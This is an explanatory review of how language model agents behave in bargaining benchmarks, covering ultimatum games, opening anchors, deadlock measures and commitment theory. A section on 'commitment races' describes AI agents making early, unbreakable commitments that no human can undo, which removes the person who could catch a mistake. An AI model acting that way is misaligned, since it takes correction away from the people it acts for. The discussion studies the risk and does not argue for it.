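# Take-it-or-leave-it offers and early anchoring in language model bargaining benchmarks

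## What are final offers, opening anchors and deadlocks, and why might they matter in AI agents?

Bargaining is how parties settle terms, such as a price, when each would gain from some agreement but they want different ones. When one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other must either accept it or go without a deal. An opening anchor is a party's first offer, which may act as a reference point and pull the final terms towards it. Economists and psychologists have long studied both in people. Researchers now study them in language models too, because companies and individuals have begun to let these models negotiate for them.

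A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a large body of examples. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a goal, instructions and a way to act, then lets it take many steps without a person approving each one. A bargaining benchmark is a fixed set of test negotiations for such agents. Its designer writes the roles, tells each side privately what a deal is worth to it, sets who may offer what and when, and scores the result. Because the designer chose both sides' values, they know whether a good deal was possible, which onlookers at a real negotiation rarely know.

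### One sale, three endings

Suppose a seller would part with a bicycle for 60 or more, and a buyer would pay up to 100. These are their reservation prices: the worst price each can accept and still be no worse off than with no deal. The range between them, from 60 to 100, is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 40, is the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates and that the price divides. A test negotiation with such a zone is a feasible case. (If the seller needed 100 and the buyer had only 60, walking away would be the right result, and nobody should count it as a failure.)

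The seller opens at 130 and the buyer at 50. Neither price could become the deal, because the buyer wouldn't pay as much as 130 and the seller wouldn't take as little as 50.

In one continuation, both sides concede, each moving from its previous offer towards the other's, and they settle at 85. The seller gains 25 and the buyer 15, so the seller's surplus share is 62.5%. In another, the seller comes down to 95 and declares that price final. The buyer accepts because gaining 5 is better than gaining nothing. The seller gets 87.5% of the surplus, a lopsided split, but the two sides' gains still total 40.

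In the third continuation, the seller comes down to 95, the buyer comes up to 65, and neither moves again before time runs out. This is a deadlock, a feasible case that ends without a deal, and the two sides lose the 40 they could have shared. The seller has moved by 35 and the buyer by 15. Both final prices are inside the zone, so either side would have been 5 better off accepting the other's last price than ending without a deal.

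All three endings follow from the same two openings, so the openings alone cannot explain the loss. First offers are nearly always incompatible, because a buyer rarely opens at or above the seller's first asking price. A party that opens so generously gives up its room to concede. Incompatible demands cause the loss only when neither side moves. An extreme opening may still contribute by using up the permitted rounds or driving the other party away, but that causal claim needs separate evidence.

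### What the standard games predict

Most benchmarks descend from three games in economic theory. The simplest is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer should claim everything and the responder should accept, as Vincent Crawford explains in *Behavioural Economics* (2013), a set of lecture slides by an economist who built some of the theory. In the bicycle sale the seller would name 100, or a hair less. (People refuse small shares often enough to spoil this prediction.)

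With alternating offers, the players take turns proposing until one accepts, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a fraction δ of what it was. The first proposer needs to offer only what the responder could get by refusing and proposing next, and the responder accepts at once. If a proposer's share is x, that offer is δx, and since the two shares add up to 1, x equals 1/(1+δ). When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the surplus, which puts the price of the bicycle at roughly 81.

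In theory, neither game ends in deadlock, because each player can work out exactly what the other will accept. The predicted offer is extreme in one game and moderate in the other.

In the mathematician John Nash's demand game, both players state their demands simultaneously. If the demands fit within the surplus, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the seller demands 35 of the 40 and the buyer demands 5, the demands form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its demand alone. Demands of 20 and 20, or 5 and 35, are also equilibria, and the equilibrium condition alone doesn't select one. Nash also argued that adding a little uncertainty to the game singles out one division, which is 20 and 20 when both parties care only about money.

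Crawford gives a reason to take this one-shot game seriously as a model of longer bargaining. If players lose nothing by waiting until the deadline, the only part of a player's strategy that matters is the lowest share the player can be brought to accept by then. The two players' lowest shares work like demands. In the third ending of the bicycle sale, each was 35, for a total of 70 when only 40 was available.

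Deadlock can arise here even if neither party tries to look tough. Suppose each party considers only two demands, 25 or 15. A party that demands 15 always gets it, but a party that demands 25 gets it only if the other demands 15. The two demands have the same expected payoff when each party demands 25 with probability 0.4, and then both demand 25 and get nothing 16% of the time. People fail at comparable rates. Crawford reports that in experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues, pairs who negotiated freely over 100 lottery tickets before a deadline failed to agree in 8% to 33% of cases, even though they knew every possible division. Failure rates were among the highest when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, such as equal tickets or equal expected winnings.

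### Binding oneself first

An offer can be final by rule, by statement or by conduct. It is final by rule when the game's designer has removed any later move, as in an ultimatum game or the last permitted round. It is final by statement when an agent writes that 95 is its last price, although it could still write 90 a minute later. It is final by conduct when the agent repeats 95 until time expires, even if it never calls the price final. Because agents don't always hold to the offers they call final, frequent ultimatum language in a transcript is weak evidence of rigidity.

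The classic reason for making an offer truly final comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observes that at any price within the zone of possible agreement, at least one party would have settled for a worse one, and the other may know it. A party concedes, he writes, "Because he thinks the other will not," so a party can gain by making itself unable to concede.

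In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit may not work, because the claim is false. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet has lowered his actual reservation price, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

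For the trick to work, the seller must see the bet. Otherwise, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The third party must also be hard to reach, or the seller could offer that person a modest sum to cancel the bet.

The seller may be attempting the same thing. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. If the parties know each other's reservation prices, whoever makes the first offer wins. But if they bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed, both may sign before either has read the other's. Each is then committed to terms the other can no longer accept, so there is no sale.

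Schelling also discusses bargaining through a representative whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. A language model agent is in much the same position if its owner has told it to pay no more than 65 and is now asleep. The instruction creates a risk of deadlock whether or not the seller's agent can see it, but it can get the buyer a better price only if the seller's agent can see it. The agent's conduct would not reveal its cause, because, as Schelling concedes, an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of such a tactic from an intuitive or accidental one.

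Crawford turned the argument into a formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates it with one small change to the payoffs. In this version, two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns its penalty for backing down, which exceeds the value of the whole pie with probability q and is otherwise zero. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other offered.

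A player who draws the prohibitive cost cannot yield. With probability q² (9% if q is 0.3), both players draw that cost, so they disagree and get nothing. For any q there is an equilibrium with this outcome, and when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some chance of disagreement. The players take this risk knowingly, each hoping to be stuck while the other is free to yield. So a deadlock between two agents does not by itself prove that either reasoned badly.

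The result depends on what the parties know. Dutta also considers a case in which costs can take any value over a range, but both players have the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to yield. In this case, there is no disagreement in equilibrium. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding and so makes the opponent more likely to stand firm, which is why each player would rather have the smaller demand. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, presents a model in which bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. However, Miettinen's (2022) survey of the theory, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, concludes that some waste can be unavoidable when commitments are costly and may fail to hold.

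People given the power to make binding demands have used it rather gently. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) had pairs divide 12 euros, with 2 going to the proposer and nothing to the responder if they failed to agree. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10, but responders demanded about half, or a little more. In another version, a laboratory form of Schelling's crossed letters, both sides could bind themselves simultaneously, and their demands clustered around an equal split. In the late rounds, almost no surplus was lost in either version, while some deals still failed in the plain ultimatum game. Commitment did little harm here because most people committed to roughly the same split. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do this too.

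### The commitment race

The worry about AI is that it makes binding oneself easier and more tempting. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI researcher who named the problem, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to an existing credible commitment because resisting would leave it worse off. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, which pushes it to commit before it has thought enough or learned enough about whom it will face.

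In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use slightly different formulas for fairness. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. People fall into similar traps, but a program that can alter its own code could perhaps make its resolve unbreakable on a whim, which a person cannot do. Kokotajlo presented this tentatively and was writing about artificial general intelligence, which is very different from chatbots negotiating the price of a bicycle.

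*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the argument to agents that act for people. The ability to commit can help agents cooperate when they have little trust in each other. But some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can undo them. This gives people a reason to leave the decision entirely to an AI agent, which removes the person who might have noticed that the commitment was a mistake.

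Critics of the race argument reply that a sensible agent would not always yield to whoever committed first. If a counterpart insists on 6 dollars out of 10, where an equal split would be 5, the agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The counterpart then expects slightly less than 5 dollars, so it gains nothing by demanding more. This works in theory, and Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle such cases gracefully, but he doubted that the systems people build will do so.

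The defence also causes some deadlocks. In the bicycle sale, a buyer who thinks 20 each is fair and meets a seller holding out for 35 would accept with a probability just under 20/35, or about 57%. The other 43% of those encounters would end in deadlock. In any single transcript, a policy meant to discourage ultimatums would look exactly like stubbornness.

The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gave a more confident reply. It originally argued that an agent can escape another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and retreated to the narrower claim that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed scheme can keep the small overlap from growing into a disaster.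 The theoretical question remains open, which is one reason to look at how actual models behave.

### What would count as evidence

A low deal rate (the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement) would not by itself support the worry, because deals can also fail when no zone of possible agreement exists, when the agents run out of turns while still conceding, or when two reasonable parties guess differently about what is fair. Extreme openings would not be enough either. If stronger models ask for 130, come down steadily and settle at 85, they are bargaining normally.

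Evidence that a race to commit causes deadlock would have to come from negotiations where a deal was possible. The agent would have to take a firm position early, while it had little information about its counterpart and still had room to concede. It would then have to hold that position after the counterpart had clearly become firm too, and the deal would have to fail as a result. To rule out an unlucky pairing, researchers would need to test the same agent against counterparts that yield and counterparts that do not. They would also need to vary whether a declared final offer is binding, since this should strongly affect how an agent behaves if it is racing to commit.

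If the worry is right, the pattern should also strengthen as models become more capable or receive more training in negotiation. The choice of opponent matters a good deal when testing for this trend. In self-play, where copies of one model take both sides, a rise in deadlocks could mean that the model has become firmer, or only that it now faces a firmer opponent.

A low deadlock rate can also be misleading. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks that researchers use to study failed negotiations between people and found that those tasks bias negotiators toward agreement. A benchmark that reuses such a task, or whose instructions tell the model that its job is to close a deal, could record almost no deadlocks even if the same agent would hold out stubbornly when its owner had told it to get the best price.

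## How do language models behave when the rules allow only one offer?

The ultimatum game is the simplest setting for studying a final offer, because the rules make the offer final and nobody has to guess whether the proposer is bluffing. Economists have run it with people since 1982, so there are plenty of human results to compare with a model's. People usually offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders usually accept. *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024) cites human experiments in which responders rejected a 10% offer about 90% of the time, even though rejecting it left them with nothing.

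Generous offers could come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal. The dictator game helps to tell these apart because it is the same division of money, except that the recipient cannot refuse. People give less in the dictator game, so part of what they offer in the ultimatum game is meant to avoid refusal.

Human offers also depend on the stakes and the instructions. In 2011 Andersen and colleagues published an experiment with 916 people in villages in northeast India, where the largest pot, 20,000 rupees, equalled about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the pot grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it and responders refused low offers less often. The average offer was 19%. However, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) point out in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that Andersen's team worded the instructions to elicit low offers,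 explaining why a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer. Calling a model "more generous than people" can therefore mean that it offers more than 45% or more than 19%, depending on which human experiment is used for comparison.

### An early test of GPT-4

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which two language models bargain through structured messages, and used it to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. One experiment is still useful because it shows how easily an ultimatum game can mislead.

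GPT-4, as responder, received every possible offer from 0 to 10 units out of 10, 20 times each. It accepted almost every offer above zero, as in the textbook solution. In a longer version of the game, Player 1 made a proposal, Player 2 made a counteroffer, and Player 1 could only accept it or leave both with nothing. In theory, the opening proposal doesn't matter, because Player 2 can ignore it. Player 1 then faces the same choice as the responder in the shorter game and should again accept anything above zero. But GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller, much as a person would, and every time it refused a positive offer, the game ended in deadlock.

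GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, so Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the rule for the famous game and failed to recognise the same problem with one more turn. Alternatively, a small counteroffer may have looked worse to GPT-4 in the longer game because it could compare the counteroffer with its own opening proposal. Either way, its acceptance of tiny offers in the classic game poorly predicted its behaviour in a slightly different one.

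In a version with more turns, larger stakes also raised Player 1's average share, which reached almost 79% when the pot was $10 billion. Apparently Player 2 would accept a huge sum immediately even if it was a small fraction of the total. This resembles the Indian results, with the important difference that the villagers could take the money home, while GPT-4 was responding to a number in a prompt.

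An experiment on the platform also showed that counting only wins can overstate the benefit of aggression. When GPT-4, as Player 2, was told to be cunning and insult its opponent, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49 out of $100, roughly what it earned without the instruction, because some of the games now ended with no agreement.

In NegotiationArena's price negotiations, which allowed up to ten turns, the seller's opening price and the final price rose together (a rank correlation of 0.716). Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. But the seller's production cost varied between games, and a high cost could have raised both prices. GPT-4 also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, sometimes absurdly. When the buyer valued the object at about ten times its production cost, the buyer's first counteroffer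 was *higher* than the asking price in 41% of games.

### What newer models offer

Later studies tested more models and varied the prompt more carefully. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Depending on the prompt, the model either divided the money between itself and another party or advised a person who was dividing it. The other party was either a person or an AI. The researchers aimed for 50 answers to each combination, and separately asked each model for the smallest share a responder should accept.

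| Model | Average share offered | Average smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came close to the textbook prediction, while two small models gave away well over half. The averages hide large variation. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44%, which is similar to what people offer, combines very different results from two roles. The model gave away about 90% when dividing money between itself and another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when advising a person who faced an AI. A company that tested the model in only one of these roles could not rely on the results to predict its behavior in the other.

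The explanations given with the generous offers were mostly about the risk of refusal. Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig, in the abstract of a revised version, describe the generous offers as a response to the risk of rejection, although giving away 90% is an odd response to that risk. They also warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what produced its offer.

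Five of these six models were small enough to run on a laptop. Gu repeated the experiment in *Is AI Becoming More Human?* with the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. All of them proposed shares between 30% and 47%, with no near-zero offers or giveaways. The extremes in the table may therefore reflect particular small models more than language models in general.

Polachek and colleagues ran a harder test by reusing the Indian instructions, which include the argument for offering as little as possible. They queried ten models 150 times in each condition, with pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees. GPT-5.1 still offered 45% on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%, all far above the 19% that people offered. Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, close to the human figure. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% (most often a single rupee) and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%.

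The researchers also ran the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, to see whether the models took the threat of refusal into account. Half of the models, including GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, offered more when the other side could refuse. The other half, including Sonnet 4.5, offered more when it could not. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish the two games. That may be right, but the ultimatum instructions also argue for a minimal offer at greater length than the dictator instructions do, and a model that follows hints in its prompt would offer less in the ultimatum game for that reason alone.

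The size of the pot had no consistent effect on newer models. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, four of the six models offered a smaller share as the pot grew, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. Only one of Polachek's ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, steadily lowered the share it offered as the pot grew.

The broadest comparison is Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, close to the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. These results are limited because most of the games lasted ten rounds, so a low offer could have consequences later, and because the frontier models completed only one run for each combination of game and opponent.

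Affonso also included Nash's game of simultaneous demands, in which Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41% of the money. Two players making such demands would never exceed the total, but they would leave 18% to 36% of it unclaimed. A model's willingness to cooperate in other games didn't predict how much it demanded in this one.

The studies don't agree on a trend. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% under a neutral prompt, while GPT-5.1, from the same company and nearly the same generation, offered 45% under a prompt that recommended meanness. The evidence does rule out a general tendency of language models to claim everything when they make the final offer.

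### What newer models accept

Araujo and Uhlig asked models for the lowest share they would accept as responders. Most gave lower limits than people, who often refuse offers below 20%. GPT-5 mini would accept almost anything. The average limits for Gemma, the larger Llama and the DeepSeek model were between 10% and 17%, while Mistral's was close to half. The models might not keep to these limits when they receive an actual offer.

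The table's averages also hide a case in which a model would fail to reach a deal with a copy of itself. Every model's average offer is larger than the smallest share it would accept, but the DeepSeek model advised people to offer an AI 10%, whatever the size of the pot. When the researchers asked the same model for the smallest share it would accept as an AI facing a human proposer, its average answer was about 27% for a $10 pot and about 13% for a $10,000 pot. It would have rejected the offer it recommended at every stake, and by Araujo and Uhlig's calculation the proposer would have lost the entire payoff. The researchers combined answers from separate conversations, so nobody played this game, but it illustrates how bargaining can fail when the proposing model misjudges what the responding model would accept.

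Prompts can also change the refusal rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment that steered models towards sadness or disgust before they answered an offer. Most of them then refused more often, as sad or disgusted people do. As with the caution about GPT-4, the paper warns that the models may be reproducing what they have read, because the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are so well documented. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) varied the personality described in the prompt. They similarly regard the resulting patterns as regularities driven by the prompt, and they don't attribute motives to the models.

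How the researcher sets up the two players also affects how closely their play matches human behavior. Sreedhar and Chilton asked GPT-4 to simulate greedy and fair players over five rounds. When one copy wrote both sides, with access to both players' plans, 50% of simulations matched the play expected from human experiments. When separate agents played the two sides, each without access to the other's personality, 87.5% did.

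### Ten rounds with the same partner

Ultimatums can also be repeated. Each offer is final for its round, but a refusal can teach the proposer to make a better offer in the next round. Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated version with 300 pairs of agents in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, as a small part of a project on simulating societies. Each agent played a character based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire.

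In a single round, the proposers offered 41.0 out of 100 on average. Over ten rounds, their mean offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. The refusal rate rose through the middle rounds to 19.0% in round 7 (57 of the 300 pairs), then fell to about 2% by the end.

One explanation is that proposers gradually tested how little they could offer, and responders refused low offers as long as refusing might improve later ones. A refusal in the tenth round cannot do this because no offers follow. If this explanation is right, many of the refusals were attempts to get better offers later, unlike refusals in a one-shot game. Testing it would require varying the number of rounds and what the agents knew about that number.

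Guan and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with repeated games between people, but Sreedhar and Chilton report that human proposers move *closer* to an equal split over several rounds. The characters also make the results harder to interpret. An agent playing a 50-year-old shopkeeper reflects the model's prediction of what such a person would do, and it could behave quite differently as somebody's purchasing agent.

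### What people expect of a model that bargains for them

People who receive a model's offer have their own ideas about what is proper. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured these ideas in two experiments with 2,658 participants after exclusions. To discourage purely personal opinions, they paid a bonus to participants who correctly guessed the most common answer.

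In the first experiment, people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 was when the recipient could not refuse. They rated an equal split as the most appropriate, whether a person chose it or a language model chose it on that person's behalf. But for every division that gave the recipient between £0 and £7, they rated the model's decision as less appropriate than the same decision by a person. This included the equal split, which they rated slightly less appropriate when the model chose it.

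The second experiment asked people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they considered it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's. The difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more out of 10, and it was not significant for low offers. Participants may have been suspicious of a machine that was too generous, but the reason can't be determined from the ratings. They found it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so.

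What people rate as proper can differ from what they do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two experiments from 2025 in which people refused unfair offers from an AI more readily. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person, as they usually do when an agent bargains for its owner. So an owner who tells an agent to make a very low final offer has little reason to expect people to be more forgiving because a machine made it.

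### One proposal, three votes

In the two-player game, it is hard to tell whether a low offer was a mistake, because the proposer doesn't know what the responder will accept. Ali (2026) removed most of that uncertainty in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Ali had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives in separate calls and told each to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly requested a plan. Another, the proposer, chose a single plan from a menu of four and put it to a vote. If anyone voted no, each group received a fallback payoff.

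The proposer could see what every plan paid to everyone, and it knew that it needed three yes votes. It could also see which plan the requesting party wanted. These are the payoffs in one of the games, with the fallback first:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P1, requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
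| P2, offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |

The requesting party asked for P1, which would have given the proposer 10 points more than the fallback, the requesting party 16 more and the third party 18 more. The proposer put P2 to the vote instead. P2 would have given the proposer 77 points but left the requesting party with 33, which is 9 below its fallback. The requesting party voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

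A selfish proposer should have chosen P4, which gives it 57 points, more than P1 does, and still leaves both other parties better off than the fallback. P2 gives the proposer 77 points if it passes and 41 if it fails, so it is the better gamble only if the requesting party is more than 44% likely to vote for a deal that makes it worse off. Nothing in the rules made that likely. And because the offer was the last move of the game, a tough proposal couldn't make anyone more willing to compromise later. The proposer ended up with 16 points fewer than P4 would have given it.

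This was the usual outcome. Ali ran 60 such games, and in every one the requesting party asked for a plan that would help everyone. The proposer put one to the vote in only 6 games. In the other 54, it offered a plan that would have lowered the requesting party's score, and the requesting party vetoed it every time. Someone who saw only the votes would think the requesting party was the obstacle, even though it had already suggested a deal that all three had reason to accept.

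For each game, Ali also ran a second copy of the proposer that could see the last column of the table, which counts how many groups gain under each plan. Everything else was the same, including the reminder about three votes, and the voters never saw the counts. Mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points, with a conservative 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5. Such an agreement passed only with the counts in 26 games, only without them in one, both ways in five and neither way in 28.

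The counts add no new information, since anyone can work them out by comparing each row with the fallback. Their large effect suggests that the proposer was failing to consider the other parties' votes rather than making a calculated bid for more.

With the counts, the model succeeded in 31 of 60 games, about as well as if it had picked plans at random. Two of the four plans help everyone, so a uniform random choice would put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote in 30 games on average. Without the counts, the model did far worse, because it was instructed to maximise its own group's payoff and so kept proposing the one plan that couldn't pass. A proposer that always adopted the request would have offered a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games. Ali didn't run votes on either of these simple policies, but the voters approved every mutually beneficial plan that reached them, so it is reasonable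 to think that such offers would have passed.

Even the successes don't show that the proposer had learned to count votes, because it could have picked any plan marked with a 3. Of the 31 deals it made with the counts displayed, 17 used the plan the requesting party wanted and 14 used the plan that gave the proposer more. A proposer that anticipated the votes and cared only about its own group would have chosen the plan that gave it more every time.

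Earlier in the study, Ali tested the effect of the veto itself. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each with eight plans, only one of which helped everyone. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, once with the parties' messages visible to the proposer and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 passed, and both helped everyone. The low deal rate under unanimity was thus partly a success, because the veto stopped harmful deals, though it couldn't make the proposer offer better ones.

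Using one model for every role limits how far these results generalize. Before the main experiments, Ali screened candidate models and required them to reject offers that would harm their own group, so the perfect veto record is partly a result of that screening. A more compliant voter might have accepted a loss, turning a deadlock into a harmful deal, and a different proposer might have noticed the problem without help. Showing how much the results depend on each role would require mixing models.

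The fixed menu probably made failure more likely too. In the game above, P2 has the largest total payoff of the four plans. If the proposer could have transferred 10 of its 77 points to the requesting party, all three parties would have done better than the fallback, and the proposer would still have had 67. Real negotiators can often adjust terms like this. They also tend to know less about each other's payoffs, which might make agreement harder. Ali did not test private information or open-ended negotiation.

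### The designer hands out the power

In all these experiments, the researchers chose who would make the only offer. The prompt told the model that it had $10 to divide, or that it controlled the ballot. The model couldn't decline the role or pay to obtain it, and it couldn't keep negotiating after the offer. GPT-5 mini's offer of 7.5% shows how it used the power it was given, but not whether it would try to acquire that power in a negotiation where it could follow its first price with a second.

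The inference also fails in the other direction. A model that offers 45% when the rules make its offer final might still announce false final prices when haggling, where the announcement is a tactic it can take back. An ultimatum game has no move like the bet Schelling's house buyer used to bind himself.

A benchmark can show whether a model seeks to make its offer final only if the model has a choice. For example, the model could either keep bargaining or give up a few points of surplus to lock its offer. Locking the offer early, before learning anything about the other side, would be the kind of evidence the commitment-race argument needs. Chlaß and Miettinen gave people a similar option by letting them announce binding demands. Multi-round negotiations are a weaker test, because a model that stops changing its offer while it still has turns left has made that offer final through its own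 behavior.

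## How do benchmarks measure opening demands, rigidity and deadlock?

In a negotiation of many rounds, a researcher must infer from the offers how much an agent asked for, whether it made concessions, and whether its firmness prevented a deal. The measures for these are easy to confuse, and the bicycle sale helps to distinguish them. The seller still needs at least 60 and the buyer will still pay up to 100. In the version that ends without a deal, the seller asks for 130, 110, 95, 95 and 95, while the buyer offers 50, 60, 65, 65 and 65.

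### The opening

The simplest measure is the seller's opening price divided by the seller's reservation price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to compare five models in a tournament. For the bicycle, it is 130/60, or 2.17. For buyers, the paper measures the fraction that the first counteroffer cuts from the asking price (80/130, or 0.62) and the fraction of the reservation price that the buyer would keep if the seller accepted that counteroffer (50/100, or 0.50).

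The seller's ratio does not depend on what the buyer can pay. If the seller had needed only 30, the same opening would have scored 4.33, although the buyer would have seen the same offer. Bergemann and colleagues reduce this problem by having every pair of models negotiate over the same 600 listings.

The ratio can also make an opening look mild when the zone of possible agreement is narrow. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house with an asking price of $240,000, which the seller would sell for as little as $225,000 and the buyer would buy for up to $235,000. The asking price is only 1.07 times the seller's reservation price, but it is a full zone width above the middle of the zone. Shah and colleagues describe their measure as the distance between the opening and that middle. For the bicycle, this distance is 50 for the seller and 30 for the buyer. Dividing by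 the zone's width gives 1.25 and 0.75, which can be compared with figures for a house.

They also fit a curve to each agent's offers. The "anchor" in that curve is the central level of all the offers rather than the opening offer, so their figures need some care. For example, a seller who opened at 130 and stopped at 95 would have an anchor of about 112.

A third approach counts how often a model opens with an offer the other side could never accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that models did this in 66% to 71% of trials when they didn't know the other side's reservation price, but in 5% to 7% when both sides knew both prices. So the same model will look much more extreme in a benchmark with private values. The measure also ignores how far an opening is past the other side's limit, so 101 and 1,000 count equally as openings the bicycle buyer could never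 accept.

None of these measures shows that the opening pulled the final terms towards it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.911 between the quantities buyers first proposed in a supply-chain game and the quantities finally agreed. But buyers with high demand opened at 78 units on average and buyers with low demand at 42, so the buyer's actual need, like the production cost in NegotiationArena, could have determined both quantities. A better test would change only the opening. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) comes closer by comparing markets with different initial prices, where higher initial prices generally led to higher final prices.

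### Movement after the opening

Bergemann and colleagues define the concession rate as the fraction of an agent's remaining room that it gives up in one round. The bicycle seller opens at 130 and can go no lower than 60, so it starts with 70 of room. Moving to 110 gives up 20 of that 70, a rate of 0.29. Moving to 95 gives up 15 of the remaining 50, a rate of 0.30. The seller then stays at 95, so the rate is zero in later rounds.

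The concession rate covers only negotiations that end in a valid deal. This seriously limits its use for studying deadlock, because the average would exclude the two rounds in which the seller stayed at 95. A model that usually concedes but sometimes refuses to lower its price and loses the sale would have the same concession rate as one that never does this.

In their list of measures, Shah and colleagues instead describe their Concession-Rigidity Index as the share of turns in which the agent doesn't concede. The bicycle seller conceded in two of its four turns after the opening, so its score would be 0.5. The table compares it with two other imaginary sellers. All three have a reservation price of 60.

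| Seller's offers | Turns without a concession | Average concession rate | Total room given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 110, 95, 95, 95 | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 130, 130, 130, 130, 61 | 75% | 25% | 99% |
| 130, 128, 126, 124, 122 | 0% | 3% | 11% |

By the count of turns, the seller who drops sharply to 61 is the most rigid and the one who lowers the price to 122 in small steps is perfectly flexible, even though the buyer can accept 61 but not 122. The last column is also needed to tell whether rigidity caused a deadlock.

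Shah and colleagues' formula defines a different index, which measures how concentrated an agent's concessions are in time. They fit an S-shaped curve, y = d + b·tanh(ax − c), to the agent's offers, where x is the turn, a sets how abruptly the offers change and b is half the total movement. The fastest part of the change takes about 1.32/|a| turns, so the index for a negotiation of T turns is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T). In a ten-turn negotiation, an agent scores 0.9 if that part takes one turn and 0.6 if it takes four.

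Because b doesn't appear in the formula, equally sudden drops from 130 to 61 and from 130 to 129 get the same score. The index measures how concentrated in time the concessions are, which is useful for studying a negotiator's timing, but a high value doesn't mean that the agent refused to yield. The fits are also unreliable because they estimate four parameters from negotiations that lasted only five or six turns on average.

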